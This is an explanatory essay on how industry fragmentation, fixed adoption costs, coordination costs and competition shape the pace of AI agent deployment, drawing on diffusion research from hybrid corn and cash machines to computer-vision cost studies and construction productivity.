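# How industry fragmentation and coordination costs govern the pace of AI deployment

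## What sets the pace at which a technology spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, both across firms (breadth) and across the work inside each firm (depth). It often takes decades, and its speed varies between technologies, industries and regions. Economists have measured it since at least the 1950s, at first mostly for farm methods and industrial machinery. The same questions about breadth, depth and speed now apply to artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software tools and acting on other systems.

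Firms of every kind can buy access to the same capable agents, but use differs widely between industries and between large and small firms. In US Census Bureau surveys that Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI by October 2026, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49. The differences must therefore come from the firms, the work they do, or their industries.

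The deployment lag is the time between when an AI system can do a kind of work and when it does a given share of that work in the economy. How much of the lag comes from industry structure is an open question.

### From capability to reorganization

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe four stages in the spread of AI. The first is the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, and the second is the development of products that use them. The third is adoption, the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. The fourth is the wider social process that raises the level of adoption and may require changes to firms, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and speed limits for each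 stage.

| Stage | Example | Yardstick | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding into the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much the product helps its users | The last mile from model to product; reliability that trails capability |
| First use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
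| Reorganization | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Industry structure mainly affects first use and reorganization. It also affects the product stage in one way, because someone has to build a version of an agent that a dental practice or a small freight broker can use, and companies build first for the customers who justify the effort.

The last stage is the hardest to predict. In their follow-up essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write that users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutional reform and coordination problems are much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernize. They also stress that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment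 means releasing a product to its users, which is instant for software. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI will behave like earlier general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving, and that delivers its full benefit only after its users make further inventions. Electricity is the usual example, since factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because better models do not remove the limits on how fast product development, learning and institutional change can happen. As part of their evidence,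 they compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most still ran on simple regression models, decades behind the research.

That evidence is strongest for closely regulated fields where errors have serious consequences. For the rest of the economy, the essay relies on historical analogy. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that a gradual start does not show that AI resembles past technologies. One can still accept the narrower claim that availability and use are different things, governed by different obstacles, without settling whether AI will take decades to spread.

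### The S-shaped curve

Plot the share of users who have taken up a technology against time and the result is usually an S: slow at first, steep in the middle, flat at the end. The most common formula for it is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of firms that have adopted the technology by time t, or the share of work that has moved to it. K is the ceiling where adoption levels off, which can be well below 100%. The midpoint t₀ is the date when A reaches half of K. The speed is r, and each year the ratio of adoption so far to adoption still to come, A/(K − A), grows by a factor of exp(r), or about 1.65 when r = 0.5. The share grows at the rate rA(1 − A/K), so growth is slow both when few have adopted and when few of the eventual adopters remain.

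The curve takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, so halving r from 1 to 0.5 doubles the time from 4.4 to 8.8 years. At A = 0.9K, exp(−r(t − t₀)) equals 1/9, so the curve reaches 90% of the ceiling ln 9 / r ≈ 2.2/r years after the midpoint. By symmetry, it passes 10% about 2.2/r years before the midpoint.

The classic application is to hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing selected inbred lines and which yields roughly 15 to 20% more than older varieties. Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed. He described each area's curve with three numbers, which were the origin (the date when the hybrid share passed 10% of its ceiling), the slope (r) and the ceiling (K). Three of the 31 states show how differently these numbers can combine. The last column gives durations calculated with the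 4.4/r rule.

| State | Passed 10% of ceiling | r | Ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | about 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Tennessee | about 1943 | 0.34 | 80% | 12.9 |
| Alabama | about 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 |

Alabama reached its midpoint of adoption about 14 years after Iowa, with about 12 of those years due to its later start and two to its slower climb. Tennessee started five years before Alabama but climbed so slowly that the two states reached 90% of their ceilings within about a year of each other. A state can therefore lag because it starts late or because adoption spreads slowly, and the two delays may have different causes.

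### What decides the start and the slope

Hybrid corn started late in the South largely because of supply. It was a method of breeding rather than a single seed, so breeders had to develop suitable hybrids for each locality separately, and seed companies went first to the areas with the densest market. Selling costs also mattered. Griliches reports that in the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90% of the seed. In the South, where farms were isolated and each grew little corn, that method was prohibitively expensive, and farmers had to get their seed from a store. Anyone who sells AI products to very small firms must similarly weigh the cost of reaching each customer against the size of the sale.

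The slope depended on the farmers, and above all on what they stood to gain. A larger gain gives a farmer more reason to switch, and it takes fewer seasons to convince him that the gain is real. Griliches used two measures of profitability: the yield of corn per acre before hybrids arrived (a constant percentage improvement is worth more bushels on good land) and the number of acres of corn per farm. Together they account for about two thirds of the variation in speed between states. Farm size mattered even though farmers could buy hybrid seed in small amounts. In the logarithmic version of the calculation, doubling the corn acreage per farm while holding yield constant goes with a rate of acceptance 23% higher across states, and about 36% higher across the smaller crop reporting districts.

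These are correlations between places, and Griliches (1960) acknowledged in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that they are hard to interpret. Places with poor corn land also had poor people, so it is hard to tell whether farmers there switched slowly because hybrid corn was unprofitable or because they were poor. The western fringe of the Corn Belt helps somewhat to separate the two explanations, since farmers there were not especially poor but still switched slowly, on land where yields were low and erratic.

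The economist Edwin Mansfield found much the same pattern in a 1961 study of twelve important innovations in four industries. In his model, the fraction of remaining firms that adopt an innovation in the next period depends on how many firms have already adopted it, how profitable it is, and how large an investment it requires. With some simplification, this produces a logistic curve. According to Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* (2005), it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to begin using an innovation, and profitability and capital cost together explained about nine tenths of the differences in speed. However, Mansfield's data came from major firms, so these figures don't cover small ones.

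Such a curve can mislead about AI in two ways. First, as Metcalfe stresses, r and K need not stay constant. Suppliers improve a product and cut its price while it spreads, partly because it spreads, so a curve fitted to the early years can mislead about the later ones. This matters a great deal for a technology that improves as fast as AI does. Second, when areas start at different dates, their total climbs more slowly than most of them do individually. Illinois as a whole had a slope of 0.79, although five of the nine districts that Griliches fitted there had slopes above 1. A curve for the whole economy will likewise climb more slowly than the curves of many industries inside it.

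### Breadth and depth

So far, "use" has covered both firms that try a technology on one task and firms that rely on it throughout their operations. In Iowa, almost no farmer planted all of his corn acreage with hybrid seed in the first year of trying it. Mansfield found that large companies also switched gradually. Of 30 American railroads that switched to diesel locomotives, more than 70% took over eight years to complete the change, and 10% took more than 14.

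The share of an industry's work that a technology does is roughly its breadth (the share of firms using it) multiplied by its depth (the share of those firms' work it does). If 70% of firms use AI, each for 5% of its work, AI does 3.5% of the work. AI use is broad but shallow. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The deployment lag depends on both breadth and depth, so counting users can make the lag seem over when most of it remains.

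### Fragmentation, concentration and coordination cost

Fragmentation is the division of an industry's work among parties that decide separately. It takes three forms. Horizontal fragmentation means that many small firms do the same work, as dental practices do. Vertical fragmentation means that separate firms handle successive or interlocking parts of one job, as on a building site with twenty subcontractors, where the electrician's schedule depends on the plasterer's. Technical fragmentation means that systems are incompatible, as when two hospitals keep excellent electronic records but cannot read each other's.

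An industry can be fragmented in one way but not in others. For example, the hospitals in a region may all belong to two large chains and still run software that does not connect. Concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by its largest firms, therefore measures only horizontal fragmentation, and does so imperfectly because a few giants can coexist with thousands of tiny firms.

Vertical and technical fragmentation slow a technology's spread mainly through coordination cost, the effort and expense of getting separate parties to agree, connect their systems and change together. A company that owns every step of a process can order the change, though it still has to carry it out. If the work is split among twenty subcontractors, they have to negotiate the change, and the one that pays for the new system may not be the one that saves money from it.

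### The hypothesis and two doubts

The strongest version of the claim that fragmentation slows deployment concerns two industries whose work the same AI agents can do equally well at the same price. Adoption will start later in the more fragmented industry, because vendors find small, scattered customers expensive to reach. It will also rise more slowly, because each small firm must go through the full trouble of adopting for a small gain, and because many gains arrive only once suppliers and customers have changed too. It may level off at a lower point, since an agent cannot do work that depends on records it cannot reach. Better agents will not close the gap if the obstacles lie between the firms. In that case, anyone who forecasts economic change from what AI can do will be years too early for large parts of the economy.

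One reason to doubt this is that small firms have less to reorganize. The owner of a dental practice with eight staff can simply decide to change how it books appointments, while a large insurer has departments, old software and procedures that people have built around one another for decades. Corn farming in the 1930s was about as horizontally fragmented as an industry can be, yet hybrid seed went from 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. The seed worked with farmers' ordinary planting machinery, and no farmer needed a neighbour's consent to use it.

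Competition may also push small firms to adopt AI. In a crowded trade, a firm that cuts its costs with AI can lower its prices and take customers from its competitors, who must then adopt AI too or close. Either way, AI does a larger share of the work. A dominant firm with secure customers can wait. But even a subcontractor eager to adopt AI, or a hospital whose rivals already have, may have to wait until another organization's system can connect to its own.

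## Fixed costs of adoption in industries of small firms

A fixed cost of adoption is a cost that each firm pays regardless of its size, such as the cost of connecting an AI agent to the firm's records. A large firm spreads this cost over much more work than a small firm does, so the same system at the same price can be profitable for the large firm and lose money for the small one. This is the simplest way that fragmentation might slow AI deployment, and it would apply even if every firm were eager to change and every system could connect to every other.

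### The adoption rule

A firm that only compares costs will adopt an AI system for a task if

S > R + F

S is what the system saves in a year, mostly in pay. R is the yearly running cost, such as computing and usage fees. F is the fixed cost per year. If the firm pays part of F up front, it must spread that sum, with interest, over the years the system lasts. At 5% interest and a life of five years, each $1 million spent at the start adds about $220,000 a year. S and R both grow with the amount of work a firm does, but F does not, so firms below a minimum size lose money by adopting.

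Suppose an industry spends $100 million a year on one task, such as processing invoices. AI saves 40% of that after running costs, but adapting the system costs each firm $300,000 a year, so a firm breaks even if it spends $750,000 a year on the task. If the industry consists of ten equal firms, each saves $4 million before the cost of adaptation, and all adopt. If it consists of a thousand, each saves only $40,000 and none adopts, although the work and the technology are the same. If a vendor instead built the system once for $300,000 a year and all thousand firms shared that cost, each would pay $300 a year plus the cost of its own connection.

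| Firms | Source of the system | Yearly saving per firm | Yearly cost per firm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each firm adapts its own | $4,000,000 | $300,000 | All adopt |
| 1,000 | Each firm adapts its own | $40,000 | $300,000 | None adopts |
| 1,000 | Vendor, $20,000 per connection | $40,000 | $20,300 | All adopt |
| 1,000 | Vendor, $50,000 per connection | $40,000 | $50,300 | None adopts |

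The vendor's building cost has little effect on the outcome because it comes to $300 per customer, and would be only $3,000 if it were ten times higher. The cost of the connection determines the outcome because no other firm shares it.

Real industries contain firms of many sizes. Suppose ten firms did half the work in this industry and 990 did the rest, and each had to adapt its own system. The ten would save $2 million each and adopt, while the other 990 would save about $20,000 each and would not. The 1% of firms using AI would then do half of the industry's work.

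When the fixed cost falls over time, the rule determines how long firms wait to adopt. Each of the thousand equal firms has to wait until the cost has dropped from $300,000 to $40,000. That takes nine years if the cost falls by 20% a year, and about three if it halves every year. A firm a tenth of their size would wait another ten years in the first case and another three in the second.

Some firms will wait even longer than the rule implies. If an adaptation costs $1 million this year and $700,000 next year, a firm should wait unless the extra year of use is worth more than $300,000. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), very large companies also choose between bearing the high fixed costs of training their own models and waiting until general-purpose systems are accurate enough.

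### The last mile

A general AI model can rarely do a particular firm's job without customization. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* uses "last mile" for the work of turning a few general systems into the many specialized ones that businesses need. One manufacturer, for example, wanted software that could look at a customer's photograph of a broken part and identify which of its own products to ship. A general model is unlikely to have been trained on enough pictures of that company's products to do this.

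Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, made the first detailed estimate of how this customization affects adoption. They chose computer vision, AI that interprets images, because researchers in that field can predict how much data and computing a given accuracy requires. In the US government's database of occupations, they identified 420 tasks that involve judging something by eye, and estimated the cost of a system that matches the workers who do them. They estimated that engineering alone would cost $1.77 million up front and about $243,000 a year in upkeep, or roughly $630,000 a year over five years.

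Their example is a small bakery whose bakers check that ingredients haven't spoiled. The task takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a bakery with five bakers each earning $48,000 a year would save around $14,000 a year by automating it. At the engineering cost above, a bakery would need about 150 bakers before the system paid for itself, even if the savings include the bakers' benefits and data and computing are free.

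Like the small bakery, most firms would spend more on automating most of their vision tasks than they would save. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for only 23% of the wages paid for vision work. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. When they assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team costing $165,000 up front and about $123,000 a year, the share of wages rose from 23% to only 49%. They attribute this to tasks being scattered across the economy, which makes even moderate development costs prohibitive.

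Cheaper systems also spread slowly because the amount of labour a firm employs varies so widely from task to task. For some tasks it is so small that a $1,000 system would not pay for itself, while for others it would justify spending $100 million. Each further step in adoption therefore needs a large percentage cut in cost. In the group's simulations, if system costs halve every year, half of the vision work becomes worth automating by 2026. If they fall by 10% a year, less than half is worth automating even in 2042.

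### Building alone and sharing

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by letting a firm choose how accurate a system to build. The firm minimizes the combined cost of the AI and the workers it still needs. A more accurate system costs more to build but reduces what the firm spends on wages.

To work out how much labour a system replaces, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that grows with the number of possible answers. Sorting photographs among 500 equally likely species starts with an entropy of about 6.2. Suppose competent workers normally reduce it to 0.2, and an AI system alone reduces it to 1.7. The system has then removed 4.5 of the 6.0 units the job requires, so in their model it replaces 75% of the labour.

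The group estimated costs by further training an image model under 80 combinations of data, training time, model size and difficulty. Each gain in accuracy cost more than the one before. With a small training budget, a system could replace 80% of the labour on a choice between two answers but only 35% on a choice among 500. A larger budget raised those figures to 91% and 75%. Partial automation is therefore often more profitable for a firm than full automation.

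Li and colleagues applied the model to the 420 vision tasks. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes. They used the language model GPT-4o to estimate how many distinct judgments each task contains, and had five researchers check the estimates. They took wages and firm sizes from official statistics.

If each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for tasks that account for 10.8% of the wages attached to work that computer vision could do (2.4 percentage points from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation). Only the largest firms reach the necessary scale, so more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing. If all the firms in a narrow industry (a four-digit code in the official classification, such as bakeries and tortilla makers) share one system, that share of wages rises to 96.7%. Sharing across the whole economy raises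 it slightly more, to 99.6%.

For firms that build their own systems, the later estimate is 10.8%, less than half the earlier 23%, even though it allows for partial automation of a task. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues assume more expensive development, with a thousand initial rounds of training instead of one and six retrainings a year instead of one. The increase from sharing systems is more robust than either figure, since Svanberg and colleagues also found a very large increase, to 88% for a system that serves the whole country.

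But the 96.7% rests on a generous assumption about sharing. Li and colleagues count the development cost once for the whole industry and add the computing each firm uses, but they include no cost of connecting each firm, as if the vendor in the invoice example could connect firms for free. The bakery with five bakers would still refuse a shared system if fitting the camera, checking the system's judgments and dealing with its mistakes cost more than $14,000 a year. The 96.7% also assumes that firms in an industry do the task in much the same way. As Svanberg and colleagues point out, a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancers in ultrasound images, although the occupational database puts both under one task.

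The model also doesn't predict when firms will start sharing AI systems. It takes wages, prices and output as given and finds the cheapest arrangement, so it can only show whether sharing would save money. Before firms can share a system, someone must build it and sell it to them. Li and colleagues write that AI services specific to an industry are generally not yet available. Svanberg and colleagues quote success rates as low as 20% in sales of business software and doubt that any outside vendor could win more than a fraction of its market. They simulated this by letting the scale at which firms can share a system grow each year. At 20% annual growth, a lot of automation followed within a decade, while at 5% it took decades.

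Several further omissions matter for anyone who wants to use the numbers:

- They cover computer vision alone. Even with one system for the whole economy, the work worth automating comes to less than 4% of all US pay.
- The engineering cost is the same for every task and comes from a single IBM project, which forecast time series and was not a vision project at all. Svanberg and colleagues took theirs from the same project. When they varied their cost assumptions one at a time, the 23% never rose above 33%.
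- Li and colleagues leave out any gain from doing a task better than people do it, any new task or product, and the cost of reorganizing work around the system.

### From costs to dates

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, project that 23% of US firms will have adopted computer vision by 2035, and that those firms will employ 60% of workers. They start from adoption levels in 2023, use training experiments to estimate the fixed cost of building a system and the running cost of using it, and assume that the price of computing keeps falling at its recent pace.

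The gap between 23% and 60% partly reflects the advantage of size. Firms with 50 or more employees make up 5% of US firms and employ 73% of workers, according to Federal Reserve tables reported by TechInformed. If firms adopted strictly in order of size, the largest 23% would employ far more than 60% of workers. The projection must include some large firms with little vision work worth automating and some smaller ones with a lot of it. Lashkari and colleagues attribute about 63% of the differences between tasks in AI's cost advantage to scale. The share was about three quarters in the March 2026 draft of *AI and Scale*, two months earlier, so the exact number is best treated as provisional.

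The main doubt about the 2035 date is whether costs other than computing will fall fast enough. Computing gets cheaper quickly and fairly predictably, and Svanberg and colleagues use an estimate of 22% a year. The costs of engineers' time and a firm's own data may not fall as quickly, and as computing becomes a smaller share of the total, those costs increasingly determine how fast the total falls. On the other hand, the projection describes systems that must be trained for each task, and most firms no longer buy AI that way.

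### Do AI agents have the same cost structure?

An agent that runs on a large language model can already read, write, use software and follow instructions, so a firm that wants it to process invoices doesn't have to label thousands of examples or train a model. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at US firms and found that most adopters rent their AI from outside providers. Few firms therefore build their own language models, and the relevant comparison is between cheap and expensive connections to rented ones.

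Svanberg and colleagues expected their economic analysis to apply broadly to language models, but with lower fixed costs, because language skills carry over between settings far better than vision skills and firms usually already have large stores of text. They still expected many firms to need to train the model further on specialized knowledge, such as details of their products. Today an agent can often look up such details in the firm's files if it has access to them.

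The cost of fitting an agent to a type of task is also falling. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent automatically redesign the harness (the instructions, tools and control steps around a model) so that a small, cheap model could do routine business tasks that normally need a leading one. This improved performance in 16 of 21 combinations of task and model, and in seven it closed the gap with the large model. The best small-model agent reached about 90% of the large model's performance at 4% of the cost. The method works because much of the difficulty is common to every instance of a task, so a vendor can solve it once for all its customers.

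A vendor cannot build a single solution for the things that differ between customers. Someone at each firm has to decide which records the agent may see and change, connect it to the software that holds them, test whether it works on that firm's cases, and answer for its mistakes. Agents that write software can do a growing share of the connecting, but the decisions take the time of someone with authority. If the owner of a small accounting office spends 100 hours a year on this work and her time is worth $150 an hour, it costs $15,000, which is most of a $20,000 saving. A firm with a hundred times as much work that runs on one set of systems might spend the same $15,000 to save $2 million.

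Supervision slows adoption more in small firms than in large ones only where it is a fixed cost. If a bookkeeper must read every invoice that an agent drafts, the reading time grows with the number of invoices. This lowers the saving in the same proportion for every firm, which delays adoption by small and large firms alike.

The number of test cases needed to establish an AI agent's error rate does not depend on the size of the firm. To be 95% confident that an agent makes mistakes in fewer than 1% of cases, a firm needs about 300 cases in a row without a mistake. A firm that handles 3,000 cases a month reaches that number in three days, while one that handles 20 a month needs 15 months. A small firm can shorten the wait by running the agent on old cases, if it has kept usable records, or by relying on a vendor's tests with other customers, if those customers' cases resemble its own.

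The best evidence against a large role for fixed costs comes from firms that don't use AI. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked such firms in its region why they don't. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), a post on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that cost was among the least common answers. About half of the non-users said their kind of work doesn't lend itself to AI, and roughly a quarter said AI isn't yet good enough to benefit them. More than a third worried about the privacy or security of their data, and a similar share worried about accuracy.

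Some of those answers describe fixed costs. Roughly a third of the non-users said they lacked staff with the skills to use AI, and even the smallest firm needs at least one such person. A firm also has to check only once that a tool keeps clients' data safe, whether it has ten clients or ten thousand. A manager who has never priced an integrated agent might well not mention cost. But half of the non-users see no use for AI, and a cheaper connection alone won't change their minds.

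The survey also shows how limited AI use is when firms avoid the fixed cost. Three quarters of the service firms and more than 90% of the manufacturers described their investment in AI as minimal to modest, which could mean using free tools. Among the firms that used AI, the median share of workers who used it was 17% in services and 7% in manufacturing. A chatbot subscription has almost no fixed cost, so it can spread through small firms quickly. The adoption rule becomes a constraint when a firm wants an agent to do a whole process in its own systems. For language models, fixed costs are therefore more likely to limit how extensively each firm uses them than how many firms use them.

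Purchase data only partly fit the fixed-cost explanation. ChatGPT Enterprise is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organizations, and buying it involves a contract and a company-wide rollout. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares US public companies in the same industry and year and finds that the top 5% by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt it. A fixed cost would produce this pattern. But among the companies that adopted it, the larger ones used it less per employee. Scale seems to help a company adopt the product but not use it more intensively. All of these companies are large, so the pattern may not hold for small firms such as dental practices.

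### Construction, where firms stayed small

Computer vision and language models are too new to show what happens to an industry whose firms stay small for half a century, so American homebuilding is a better example. Its firms are among the smallest of any industry that makes physical goods, and its productivity has fallen.

*Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) traces the number of homes built per construction worker back to 1900. That number was flat until about 1940, grew rapidly until 1970, often faster than output per worker in the car industry, and then fell sharply. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity*, puts today's level close to that of the 1930s. Over a similar period, the number of cars built per worker each year rose from 4.8 to about 25. The boom from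 1940 to 1970 shows that homebuilding can become more productive.

D'Amico and colleagues blame land-use regulation, which spread around 1970. In their model, a builder is less likely to get a permit for a large project than for a small one, so builders propose smaller projects. Firms then shrink as well, because a manager can oversee two sites of a hundred houses more easily than a hundred sites of two. A smaller firm has fewer houses over which to spread the cost of a new method, so it invests less in technology. In terms of the adoption rule, the regulation keeps S low. Ordinary barriers to entry instead leave fewer, larger firms.

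Two fifths of employees in the construction of new single-family homes work in firms with fewer than five people, compared with 2% in manufacturing. In the 1960s, the biggest builders built thousands of homes on single tracts of more than 5,000 acres, and the share of housing in large projects has since fallen by over a third. Where land-use rules are stricter, construction firms are smaller and take in less revenue per employee. Patents per employee in construction kept pace with those in manufacturing through the 1950s, but after 1970 they declined while patents per employee in manufacturing soared.

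The share of the stagnation that comes from firm size is much less certain. Builders with at least 500 employees complete four times as many homes per employee as builders with fewer than 20. In the April 2026 version of their paper, D'Amico and colleagues still calculate that residential builders would be about 60% more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes, assuming that half of the link between size and productivity is causal. The data don't establish that half is the right share.

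The true share could be lower for several reasons. Efficient builders win business and grow, so productivity may cause size. Large builders may put up simpler houses or hand more work to subcontractors, whose employees don't count as theirs. Strict rules are most common in expensive coastal cities, which also differ from other places in many ways. Even where size raises productivity, the reason may be repetition, since a crew that builds the same house a hundred times on one site gets faster without new technology.

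That last possibility matters most for AI. If large builders do better mainly because of repetition on site, small builders may not be slow to adopt, and an agent that prepares bids or permit applications could reach them as easily as hybrid seed reached small farms. If large builders do better because they can afford new methods, cheap AI models will not be enough, and vendors will have to make connection worthwhile for firms with fewer than five people. Mergers could solve this in some industries, but in homebuilding the permit rules that made firms small would still limit the size of their projects.

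## How competition changes the incentive to adopt

The adoption rule compares a firm's savings with its costs and ignores what other firms do. But a firm may also adopt AI to take customers from its rivals or to avoid losing its own. An industry of many small firms often has less scale and more rivalry, so fragmentation could slow adoption by limiting scale while also speeding it up through competition.

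### Firm size and rivalry

Rivalry here means how easily a firm loses customers when a competitor offers a lower price or better service. Small firms do not always face strong rivalry, and large firms sometimes do. A small dental practice in a remote town may have patients with nowhere else to go, while the largest airlines match one another's fares on hundreds of routes.

Market concentration is a poor guide to how hard firms compete. Two supermarkets across the road from each other may compete harder than fifty plumbers who each have more work than they can handle. The margin, which is the price of a unit minus the cost of producing one more, is often a better guide, because a firm whose customers can easily leave cannot charge much more than that cost.

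### What a firm gains from adopting

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Joseph Schumpeter argued that large firms with some shelter from competition drive technical progress. These firms can fund risky investments from their profits and expect to keep the gains long enough to recover the cost. On this view, small firms with thin margins lack the money to change and have little reason to.

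Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from adopting a new method than a competitive firm does. A monopolist already earns a profit, and the profit from the new method partly replaces it. The monopolist also keeps output low to hold up its price, so it saves on fewer units.

Suppose that at a price of P dollars customers buy 100 − P thousand units a year, and that a new method cuts the cost of a unit from $40 to $30. The monopolist's best price falls from $70 to $65, its sales rise from 30,000 to 35,000 units, and its profit rises from $900,000 to $1,225,000, a gain of $325,000. In a competitive industry using the old method, the price is $40, no firm makes a profit, and customers buy 60,000 units. A firm that has the new method to itself can supply the whole market at just under $40 and earn almost $600,000. If the method costs $450,000 a year, adopting it is profitable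 for the competitive firm but not for the monopolist.

Arrow's result depends on the firm having the method to itself, but any firm can rent the same AI models. If all the competitors adopt together, the price falls towards $30 and customers get nearly the whole gain. A competitive firm would then adopt to get a head start and to avoid the losses of being last.

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole model two firms choosing when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. In the earlier example, a firm can adapt a system for $1 million now or $700,000 next year. If the extra year of use saves it $200,000, it waits. If a year's head start over a rival would also bring in customers worth $150,000, the extra year is worth $350,000 and the firm adopts now. The rival can make the same calculation, so each firm has a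 reason to adopt a little before the other. The first adoption date gets earlier until adopting early costs so much that the leader earns no more than the follower.

Rivalry can also delay adoption in their model. If the second firm would follow almost immediately, a head start is worth little, and both firms may prefer to adopt late because moving first would only set off spending that leaves them both worse off. The incentive to adopt AI therefore depends heavily on how quickly a rival can copy the change. A rival can buy the same subscription in an afternoon, but it may need a year or more to catch up with a company that has rebuilt its claims department around agents.

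### The cost of interrupting work

Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, gave another reason why monopolies might adopt new technology slowly. Firms often struggle to fit a new technology into their operations and must produce less for a while. Holmes and colleagues call this a switchover disruption. It costs the firm the profit on lost or delayed sales, so firms that earn the most per sale lose the most by switching.

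Suppose two firms each sell a million units a year, and the first earns $30 a unit while the second earns $2. Either firm would lose 10% of a year's output, or 100,000 units, by switching, and would then save $1 a unit, or $1 million a year.

| Margin per unit when the firm switches | Profit lost during the switch | Time to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | $3,000,000 | 3 years |
| $2 | $200,000 | about 10 weeks |
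| $1 (a rival has already switched and cut its price by $1) | $100,000 | about 5 weeks |

The figures in the first two rows hold only if the firm keeps the dollar it saves. A firm with a $30 margin and no close rival probably does. A firm with a $2 margin probably has competitors who will copy the switch. If they catch up and push the price down within a month, the firm will have kept about $83,000 of the saving, less than half of what the switch cost. Firms in a highly competitive trade may therefore all hesitate to switch first.

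The third row shows why the others would soon follow once one of these firms switched. A rival's $1 price cut halves the profit of a firm with a $2 margin, and switching restores it. The same cut would take only a thirtieth of the profit of the firm with the $30 margin.

How much AI disrupts work depends on whether a firm can run the old process alongside the new one. An insurer can have an AI agent draft decisions on claims that its staff are handling anyway, so it loses little output. A busy clinic that retrains its receptionists has to see fewer patients that week. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* reports that companies in the early stages of adopting AI were 1% to 3% less profitable than companies that had not adopted it, while those that had embedded it deeply were about 6% more profitable. Disruption during the switch would produce that dip, but so would struggling companies trying AI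 first. The higher profits could also arise because the most profitable companies can best afford to embed AI deeply.

### Cash machines, scanners and machine tools

Cash machines provide a fairly clean test of how competition affects adoption, because banks could buy much the same machine but competed in local markets with very different structures. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, estimated how likely a bank without cash machines was to start using them, given its size, its market and the regulations it faced. Larger banks were more likely to adopt, and so were banks in more concentrated local markets. The first result fits the fixed-cost rule, and the second favours Schumpeter over Arrow.

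The adoption of optical scanners in food stores supports Arrow's view, at least at first. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1987) found that the early adopters were leading non-chain firms with large stores, in less concentrated markets where incomes and wages were high. As other firms followed, differences in concentration, market share and size mattered less. *Interindustry and Interfirm Differences in the Rate of Diffusion of an Innovation* (Romeo, 1975) found that numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following a program, also spread faster in less concentrated industries. However, Romeo compared whole industries, which also differ in other ways, such as how well the tools suit the parts they make.

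Part of the disagreement probably arises because scanners and cash machines had different uses. A scanner mainly saved labour at the checkout, which helps to explain why stores in high-wage areas adopted first, and it saved little until manufacturers had printed barcodes on most products. A cash machine attracted customers, and it was worth more to a bank that could put machines in many places. Saloner and Shepard (1995), in *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects*, found that banks with more branches and more deposits adopted earlier, and that branches had the larger effect. A bank in a concentrated market often owns a large share of the local branches, so it may have adopted early because its customers could use the machines all over town, rather than because it was sheltered from competition.

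Studies can also report effects of different sizes because they observe the same technology at different stages of adoption. *Behind the Diffusion Curve*, another analysis of cash machines, found that concentration sped up adoption only while few banks in the market had them. As with scanners, market structure affected which firms adopted early more than which eventually adopted. Differences in timing cannot explain, however, why concentration encouraged early adoption of cash machines but discouraged early adoption of scanners.

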